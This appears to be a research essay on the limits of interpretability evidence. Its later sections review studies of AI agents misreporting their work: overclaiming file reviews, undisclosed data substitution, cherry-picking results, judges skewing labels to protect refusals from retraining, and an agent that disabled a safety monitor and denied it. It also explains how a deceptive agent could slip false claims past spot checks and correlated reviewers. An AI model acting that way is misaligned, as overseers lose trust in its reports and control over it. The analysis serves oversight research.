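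The single ablations can't distinguish "either head is enough" from "neither head matters", but the joint ablation can. Reporting only the joint ablation would be just as misleading, because an agent could then claim that both heads are necessary. All three results are needed to tell the four hypotheses apart.

This happens in the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence, where eight backup heads can take over from head 9.9 and the two other main heads that copy the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far GPT-2 small's score for the correct name exceeds its score for the other name. The margin was 2.57, and removing the three main heads changed it by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The agent that studied head 9.9 recorded a fairly small drop when it ablated that head, perhaps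 partly because other heads compensated.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement made on one part at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and look for heads whose effect is larger without the main heads. When a known backup and another head are picked at random, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

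But the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Testing them all would take a lot of compute, so an agent has to choose a few combinations. If it reports that a head "has no effect", it should state what else was intact during the test.

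### What it means to remove a part

Researchers who ablate a part of a model have to replace its output with something, because later layers use that output. The usual methods are zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation, which substitutes the part's output on another prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, not a neutral one.

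Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, and later layers rely on that value. Zero ablation may ruin the model's answers, while mean and resample ablation change nothing, because both put back a 5. The model's answers depend on the constant, but the component carries no information about the prompt. An agent could report that the component is essential or that it is irrelevant, and have an experiment to support either claim.

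Resample ablation can also miss parts of a circuit that carry information. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example in which the model reads computer code and must work out whether a variable is a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that share a variable name. If a part copies the name, swapping its output between the two prompts replaces the name with itself, so the test misses that part. Mean ablation finds it because it averages over many names.

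Such differences have appeared in published circuits. In the original analysis of the Mary-and-John circuit, which used mean ablation, the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found systematically lower scores with resample ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole components, not individual connections. According to the paper, another method might have led the original researchers to a different circuit, and so to a different algorithm.

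More recent work has found larger gaps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that keeping a comparison set of attention heads and zeroing all others sometimes preserved more of a Llama model's accuracy than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. This may be because zeroing the other heads also switched off some that were interfering.

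Different ablation methods sometimes agree. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that continues the pattern when it sees sums whose answers are all one too high. When the researchers ablated certain heads, the model went back to ordinary addition, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values from particular prompts. Agreement like this makes a claim much more convincing than any one of the three results would.

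### How much of an attribution graph is a choice

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced each other and the output. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a typical graph has features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The raw graph can contain thousands of features, and what the reader sees depends on which prompt the researcher picks, which features are pruned, and how the remaining ones are grouped under labels.

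What a feature seems to do depends on the prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature that activates on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a detector for that word. On five other prompts, it also activated on words such as "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital". The feature seems to prepare the model to output "capital", which would not have been clear from the Dallas prompt alone.

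Pruning determines which features can appear in a graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used one setting that kept about 585 features per graph and another that kept 40 to 80. For one of their 100 questions about capitals, the pruned graph had no feature for the intermediate state or country. A reader couldn't tell from that graph alone whether the model had skipped this step or pruning had removed the feature for it.

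Patel and colleagues also automate the grouping. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from texts that activate it and sorts the descriptions into labelled groups. The researchers give it the prompt and the subject model's top three predictions, and instruct it to leave out weakly related features and drop groups with no clear connection to the reasoning or the answer. This makes the graph readable, but it also favours features that fit the expected explanation. On the capitals questions, the system left 40% of the features ungrouped. When the researchers used the model's individual neurons instead of learned features, it left 78% ungrouped, and the graph for a question about Burlington no longer had a "Vermont" group.

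The system works well on questions like the Dallas one. It found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases, and suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely. It did much worse on about 200 addition problems. Earlier research had found that language models estimate the rough size of the sum while separately working out the exact digits, but only 12 of the 1,885 groups had labels that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most labels described digits or symbols in the problem. Even so, the labels scored well on the usual tests. Given a group's label, a language model could pick out the feature that belonged to it from ten candidates 87% of the time. These tests measure whether a group is coherent, which it can be without explaining anything about how the model adds.

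*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a language model's judgement. It calculates how much each input word contributed to a neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word, then groups neurons with similar profiles. The researchers still set the pruning threshold and the number of groups by hand. A language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and the system keeps the one that best predicts the group's profile. On eight groups that humans had already identified, these descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because its score comes from the best of 20 attempts.

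Some of the labels held up when Arora and colleagues intervened. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. The results were more mixed for a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model normally gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses. Switching off "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. Two other groups had the opposite effect to the one their labels suggest. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the rate to 56%, and switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero. Arora and colleagues report all of these figures, but a write-up that included only the results that matched the labels would make the labels look much more reliable.

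Very different groupings can also pass the same intervention test. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's system put 458 features into eight groups, while human annotators put 21 features into five. The researchers then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones, and none with random features. Both groupings clearly contain something real, but we can't use this test to choose between them.

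### Stating what would make a claim unique

Two position papers from 2026 ask researchers to be explicit about these gaps. Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and on what basis. They also want authors to list the assumptions that single out one mechanism, explain what evidence would count against each, and discuss how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't activate a route the model normally leaves unused, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Claims about features also need an assumption about the dictionary. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on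 the same data.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in ten well-known papers. They report the same result for a further 30, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't check whether the full papers had such a section. The smaller audit is better evidence, though it had a single coder and Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately. They acknowledge that a required section could become boilerplate. That risk seems greater with an interpretability agent, which can write a plausible list of assumptions without testing any of them.

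Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity a study is trying to measure, the interventions it allows, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In the two-head example, an agent that ran only the single ablations would have to say that its results fit both "either head is enough" and "neither matters". This is more useful than a general warning about limitations because the reader can see which experiment to ask for next.

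Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. In a typical case, a patching experiment shows that changing some components changes the behaviour, and the researchers then say they have found "the" circuit. The experiment doesn't show that the model needs those components, or that no other components could produce the same behaviour.

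### Whether a useful explanation is enough

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They describe a dispute over a patching method. Critics argued that the method could activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and defenders answered that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If a team wants to change a model's answers about state capitals, it may not care whether its explanation has 21 features or 458.

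This position is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim to have found *the* mechanism and limiting the explanation to uses that someone has tested. Rival accounts of a circuit often predict different experimental results, unlike the two formulations of mechanics. In the two-head example, "neither head matters" correctly predicts the result of removing either head alone, but not the result of removing both.

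Joshi and colleagues make this argument against purely practical standards. Success on a test task is a good guide to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere, so the identifiability problem remains. They use refusal as an example. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, researchers can influence refusals under the conditions they tried. They haven't shown that the change will work on a new jailbreak, or that the model has no other way to produce a harmful answer.

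## What agents have been found to leave out of their reports

Several recent studies compare AI agents' reports with what the agents did. Most look for mismatches between a report and the code or run record behind it, so they can miss selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests for selection most directly, but it covers automated machine-learning research in general. The rates in these studies don't measure intent.

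### Thirty interpretability projects checked against their code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 30 interpretability projects by examining their code and data as well as their write-ups. Human researchers produced ten of the projects and agents produced 20. Ten of the agent projects tried to replicate a known result, such as the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence, and the other ten investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

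The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, was an AI system that runs on Claude Code. It answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out every step of the plan, and whether the main results include error bars or another measure of uncertainty. It also runs the code, and a fresh session of the model repeats the study from the plan and code without seeing the report. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results, allowing a difference of up to 5%. MechEvalAgent also tries to find at least one new model and one new example on which the finding holds.

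More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, meaning that the plan, code, results and conclusions did not fully fit together. These figures overstate the problem, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three evaluation runs, and many reproducibility failures were ordinary coding errors, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which the research agents often fixed a few steps later. The human projects passed 78.9% of the checks overall, only slightly more than the agents' projects, which passed about 75%.

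The agent-written projects differed most clearly from the human ones in how they reported uncertainty. All 20 agent-written projects failed the check for error bars or similar measures, while six of the ten human projects passed. Without this information, a reader can't tell a stable effect from one that depends on a few lucky prompts.

Three of the paper's authors completed the same checklist by hand, one per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the human experts had missed, and it agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. The researchers also tested two restricted versions, one that saw only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, lower than random guessing would achieve on yes-or-no items. Both versions failed projects too readily, so their verdicts did little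 to distinguish good work from bad.

The checklist doesn't cover whether the report mentions every experiment the agent ran, so an agent could leave out its failed experiments and still pass, as long as the remaining results matched the code. The failure rates therefore don't measure selective reporting, although some individual cases come close to it.

### Twenty examples out of a whole dataset

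In one replication, the agent looked for the circuit that completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". It evaluated the circuit with a correlation score based on logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and got 0.66. When MechEvalAgent repeated the evaluation, it got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs.

Bai and colleagues traced the difference to a line of code that limited the calculation to the first 20 examples. The agent's report named the metric but did not mention this limit, although the instructions called for the full dataset. The human expert who reviewed the project did not notice the discrepancy.

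The omission made the circuit look slightly worse, so it doesn't seem like an attempt to impress anyone. An agent that never computed the score on the full dataset would not know whether using the subset had raised or lowered the result. The reader didn't know either, and the agent could have written exactly the same report if the full dataset had given 0.40.

In other projects, the agent's conclusions contradicted its own results. In a replication of the Mary-and-John study, the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the correct name, meaning that on its own it slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it may have been repeating the published finding from memory. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the agent's circuit had only 0.73 times the effect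 of a random ablation, which is evidence against the circuit's importance.

The case closest to selective reporting came from a project on instructions in different languages. The agent gave a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as if it covered the whole task, but the number came from translation alone. A human expert caught this, but MechEvalAgent did not.

Some omissions have harmless explanations that can be found only in the code. An expert criticised one agent for switching without justification to GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The code showed that the agent switched only when another model failed to load. Human researchers leave things out too. One published project reported tests of how well its method resisted attacks, but its repository lacked the code for those tests.

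An agent can also report accurate results but describe the study inaccurately. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, helped a researcher prepare a paper. The model presented correct tables from the result files but misdescribed the purpose of a script, wrongly stated that the study lacked a particular test, and based a critique on a design it had not checked. This is a single anecdote, but checking only the numbers would have missed these errors. The author found them by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the source documents.

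In *FabScore*, Zhao, Ng and colleagues (2026) also use "fabrication" for some of these misdescriptions, when a paper describes a method that the code does not implement. Their definition does not cover selective reporting.

### Features that passed the agents' own tests

Tan and colleagues used texts and prompts that their agents never saw to test the features the agents had chosen. Across 20 tasks, the researchers compared these features with ones that human experts had picked.

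The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding selective features, which activate more on texts about a concept than on other texts. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91 out of 100, compared with 98.92 for the experts. Roughly speaking, Kimi K3's features activated more on a text about the right concept than on a control text 96% of the time, and the experts' features did so 99% of the time.

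The agents did much worse at steering, which tests whether a feature can change what the model writes. The researchers added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, and a language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expressed the concept. The score, with negative values set to zero, was

$$100\times\frac{T_f-\max(T_{\text{base}},T_{\text{random}})}{4},$$

where $T_f$ is the average rating with the feature, $T_{\text{base}}$ is the rating without any intervention, and $T_{\text{random}}$ is the rating with a random direction of the same size. The best agent on this measure, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, and the experts' features scored 57.75.

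The agents could measure activations during their search but could not try steering, so this gap was not an omission on their part. But it shows how incomplete a report based only on activations can be. On six prompts intended to produce Portuguese, the features submitted by four of the agents produced no Portuguese.

One of those four features came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested the same feature during its own search. The feature's activation reached 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings, compared with 20.96 for the experts' feature, but it was zero on a Portuguese request for a restaurant table. A report that showed only the Sunday passage would make Luna's feature look better than the experts', even though it missed an ordinary piece of Portuguese.

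The choice of tests can also make a good feature look bad. The experts' feature reached 33.67 on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language, higher than on the Sunday passage. Someone who showed only those two texts could argue that the feature tracks Portuguese as a topic rather than the language itself. But on the separate evaluation texts, the feature ranked every Portuguese text above every control.

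Misreading measurements had more serious consequences in some cases. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese even though it responded more strongly to English. The feature scored 41.7 for selectivity on the separate texts and zero for steering. A reader would need to see the agent's own measurements, not just its conclusion, to correct the mistake.

The agents also disagreed about which faults were acceptable. When searching for a feature for property listings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a candidate because it also responded to other kinds of advertisement, but Kimi K3 accepted it. The candidate steered the model slightly more strongly than the alternative feature (0.944 against 0.900, out of a maximum of 1), but it made 52.5% of the outputs repetitive, incoherent or otherwise unusable, compared with 32.5% for the alternative. The steering score does not measure this damage,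 so an agent that reported only the higher score would leave out a good reason to choose the other feature.

### Claiming to have read every file

An agent overclaims when it reports work that, according to its own run record, it did not do, whether intentionally or not. For example, an interpretability agent would overclaim if it looked at the results for 60 prompts and wrote that it had checked all 200. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming in coding agents. One of these was Claude Code, which Khan and colleagues used to investigate circuits.

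OverclaimBench has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files. One task is to turn a software team's backlog into a plan, another is to check a collection of mathematical proofs, and the other three are code reviews. The files fit within each model's context window, and the researchers did not break any tools or put the agents under pressure. The prompts also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, so an agent that did not mention unread files was leaving out something relevant to the request.

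The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's tools had returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either falsely claimed a complete review (52.8% of incomplete runs) or did not disclose the gap (27.5%). The agents disclosed the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

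Models misled readers in different ways. In its 61 incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 either admitted the gap (25 runs) or falsely claimed to have read everything (36 runs). Grok 4.6 made only eight false claims in 82 incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in another 54. A fact-checker looking only for false sentences would rate Grok 4.6 much more favourably, even though it left readers unaware of the gap in a larger share of its incomplete runs (76%, compared with 59% for Opus 5).

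The researchers had planted defects in the files, which let them see what the false claims concealed:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and did not disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. The agents that made false claims missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read part of every file, and their readers had no warning that the review was incomplete.

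In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take on parts of a task. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but when reviews were still incomplete, the main agent misled the reader in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This matters for interpretability systems that split hypotheses, experiments and writing among several agents, because the agent that writes the report may not know what the others skipped.

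These rates come from demanding tasks and probably do not apply to agents' work in general. The researchers designed the files to require a thorough review, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus models, which may have biased the comparison against those models. They suggest that agents overclaim because training rewards reports that look complete when graders can't tell whether the agent did the work, but they did not test this. The benchmark measures false or missing statements about how much the agent read, not whether an agent that read everything reported its findings selectively.

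### Why a short report refers to few actions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to only 9.4% of the actions the agent had taken.

Most of this gap follows from brevity and the way the researchers counted. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions could refer to no more than

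$$\frac{4}{59}\approx 6.8\%$$

of them. The average is higher because some sessions were much shorter. Suppose an agent writes that it searched the code for every use of a function. This may accurately summarise 15 searches, but under the matching rule it covers only one.

An interpretability report would also score badly. Haklay and colleagues' agent condensed about 14 tool calls per component into a summary of one to three sentences. If each sentence described one call, even a fair three-sentence summary would cover only about a fifth of them. Omitting most actions is normal, and the omission rate doesn't measure whether the omitted actions would have changed the reader's mind. In the coding sessions, the share of omitted actions was only about 1.6 percentage points higher when a developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

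One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The agents may have believed what they wrote. An interpretability agent could make the same mistake by reporting that an ablation "confirmed" its hypothesis when it had written the ablation code but never run it.

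The study does not give a reliable rate for such claims. A language model judged that the logs did not support 35.3% of claims overall. A person checked 99 of its verdicts and accepted only 36% of those claims as supported, compared with the model's 67%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the overall estimate.

The researchers also tested whether agents' reports resemble their original plans more than their actual work. They sorted planned, executed and reported steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared the order of the types. When agents had departed further from their plans, their reports tended to look more like the plan than the log of what they did. For an interpretability agent, this would mean describing the experiments it intended to run and leaving out its departures from the plan.

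However, the measure itself produces part of this pattern. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so a report can overlap more with the plan than with the log only when the agent has departed from the plan. The reports that resembled abandoned plans are still worth noticing, but the median report has four claims, so a single claim can change the comparison a great deal.

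### Choosing the result with the best score

Luo and colleagues tested selection more directly in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine-learning project from the initial idea to the finished paper. Both had to develop a method for classifying sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The researchers invented the task so that the systems couldn't rely on published results.

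In one experiment, researchers asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18.0% when it could not. This looks like a preference for datasets on which high scores are easy to get. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty, in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

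Another experiment found that agents sometimes changed their data without disclosing it. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. It got these scores without training on the test data. In these four runs and one other, it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with new data of its own, and the finished papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The reason given in its logs was that the new data would allow faster training or prototyping. That is a reasonable motive, but readers needed to know that the data had been replaced.

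These cases resemble the acronym project, where the agent also used a subset of the data without mentioning it. The full data gave a slightly better result in that project, but in these cases a reader could take a perfect score as evidence that the method had mastered a difficult benchmark, when the system had not used the benchmark as supplied.

The systems did not show every bias that the researchers looked for. In one test, they could choose between two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, and the researchers arranged the errors so that one measure would look better than the other. The systems' choices were arbitrary, but neither system consistently reported the better-looking measure. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the measure that the instructions listed first. In all 20 runs where one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure, whether or not it gave the better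 result. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures and sometimes replaced them with its own.

The strongest evidence of selection concerns how each system chooses which experiment to carry forward. Both systems score candidate experiments and pick the most promising one. The researchers gave this scoring step sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst by their results on the training and validation data, which are used to develop and choose a method. At first, the results on the test data, which should be used only for a final check, followed the same ranking. The researchers then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. If the systems ignored the test results, their choices should have stayed about the same.

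| System | Candidate | Chosen with original test results | Chosen with reversed test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

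Only the test results changed in this experiment, which shows that they influenced the choice. The system normally gives the scoring step these results, so a writing agent that received only the winning experiment could describe it honestly and still pass on a biased result.

The bias is larger when the test is noisier. Suppose an interpretability agent has five descriptions of a component, each correct on 70% of all possible prompts, and tests each on a separate random set of 100 prompts. The best description will score about 75% on average. With only 20 prompts per description, it will score about 82%. With 10,000 prompts per description, as many as the examples Luo and colleagues used, choosing the best score would add only about half a percentage point. Interpretability agents often work with small sets of prompts, where the bias is largest.

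The tests date from 2025, and both systems used models well behind today's. Newer models may follow instructions about data and metrics better. But the selection in the last experiment came from how the systems compared candidates, and a more capable model in the same arrangement would still see the test results before choosing.

The researchers also asked a language model to detect projects with this selection problem. It identified 32% of them from the paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code. The share of sound projects it wrongly flagged rose only slightly, from 25% to 27%.

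### Agents that reported their failures

Agents do not always favour attractive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. This question led the agent to look for useful signals in the model's internals. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus computing power for experiments.

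The researchers read the agents' raw output and code and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents began with more marketable claims, dropped them when experiments failed, and wrote up negative results. They also supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. Among the researchers' colleagues, seven of the 11 who answered a question about this had predicted that the agents would manipulate or cherry-pick their results. When the researchers repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

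Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught all five cases, and none reached the final papers. It had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work, which may help explain why delegation went better here than in OverclaimBench, although the tasks were also very different.

The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the main study had only two runs and the agents knew that reviewers would grade their papers by the standards of a leading AI conference. The search for misconduct covered hidden or misrepresented experiments, but not whether the agents chose their evidence fairly. David Africa, an author of the original personas paper who reviewed the agent's version, thought its results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices" and that its five main personality traits looked hand-picked. The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same complaint,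 calling the traits the "friendliest possible case".

In the tabular-data project, the agent tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had reported its failures, but it had not tried enough alternatives to support a broad negative claim. An interpretability agent would make the same mistake if it ablated six heads, found no effect, and reported that no head in the model performs the task.

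Both reviewers rejected the papers and found them hard to follow. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Africa said the finished personas paper was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done and found.

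## What changes when the agent means to mislead

Ten successes picked from 40 prompts are equally weak evidence whether the agent dropped the failures on purpose or by oversight. Intent matters when somebody checks the report. A careless agent doesn't choose its omissions to avoid the check, so the check has a fair chance of finding them. An agent that means to mislead can predict what the reader is likely to check and report selectively on something else.

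In the acronym project, the agent computed its score on only 20 examples, and a rerun on the full dataset gave a different score. An agent that expected this rerun and wanted to exaggerate its result would have used the full dataset and left out something the rerun didn't cover.

### A check the author expects

Suppose a check passes every true claim and catches 80% of careless agents' false claims. A true claim from a careless agent is then five times as likely to pass as a false one (100% versus 20%). Now suppose an agent knows what the check is and submits only claims that will pass it. Its false claims then pass as often as its true ones, so a pass gives the reader no information about whether a claim is true.

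Usually the reader can't tell which kind of author wrote the report. Let $d$ be the share of false claims whose authors would get them past the check regardless, and let $c$ be the share of the other false claims that the check catches. The likelihood ratio for a pass is

$$\frac{1}{d+(1-d)(1-c)}.$$

With $d$ at 10% and $c$ at 80%, a pass favours a true claim by only 3.6 to 1. Raising $c$ to 99% increases this ratio to only 9.2, whereas it would increase the ratio from 5 to 100 if every author were careless. Even if the check caught every careless error, the ratio would be $1/d$, which is 10 to 1 here. To do better, the reader has to reduce $d$, for instance by choosing some tests after the agent has submitted its report.

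Spot checks also lose much of their value. If 20 of a report's 200 claims are false through carelessness, a random audit of 20 claims has an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. A deceptive agent may need only one false claim, and the same audit has a 10% chance of finding it. The other 199 claims, all accurate, would make the report look unusually reliable.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

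The obvious remedy is a second opinion. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of false claims will both miss only 1% of them. But if they fail for the same reason, they miss the same claims, and the figure stays at 10%. In general, if each reviewer misses a share $p$ of false claims and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations in AI judges that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on more than 90% of 400 pairs. Yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 10% of false claims would both miss about 6% of them.

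A reviewer model from another company may not help much. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). When the researchers trained two copies of a small model with different random seeds, the second copy added only about a tenth as much to the panel as an independent judge would. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

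*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, more capable reviewers will each miss fewer false claims, but a second reviewer's agreement will add less evidence that a claim is true.

Judges can also be unanimous and wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Together, the nine models carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, so some of these errors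 may be defensible readings.

None of these models was trying to get a false claim past another. A reviewer's 10% miss rate is an average over many false claims, but a deceptive agent doesn't choose its claims at random. If it runs on the same model as the reviewer, it can favour false claims that it would accept itself, and the reviewer may then miss nearly all of them. Agents could also work together. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that models instructed to cooperate could give an overseer misleading feature explanations that scored about as well as reference ones. A smaller test in the paper found signs of scheming in a model that had a motive but no instruction to cooperate.

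Reviewers may also agree because they favor the same outcome. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. When told that this answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, five Claude judges gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of calls. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74% to 3%.

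Part of the problem was a loose definition. Some judges reasoned that the model had followed its developer's guidelines and so had, in a sense, complied. A stricter definition cut the wrong labels to between 7% and 23%, partly because several judges declined to answer. But some judges acknowledged in their reasoning that the model had refused, then chose the wrong label because of the label's consequences. A second Claude judge with the same concern would have confirmed the first judge's label. Judges from other companies were wrong much less often (1% to 14%), though the researchers had selected transcripts that touched on values Claude models tend to defend.

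Review by another agent can still work well against ordinary errors, as the main agent's checks on its subagents did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Nothing suggests that the subagents had tailored their false results to pass those checks.

### Agents that gave false accounts of their conduct

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent migrating a program had removed the program's connection to a safety monitor so that the code matched a reference version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor".

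The statement was false, but it is unclear why the agent made it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, and that it had no satisfying explanation yet. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that the company had not decided whether its agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. The agent may have lost track of what it had done by the time it answered the user. The removal itself is harder to explain as an oversight, because the agent had considered whether to keep the monitor.

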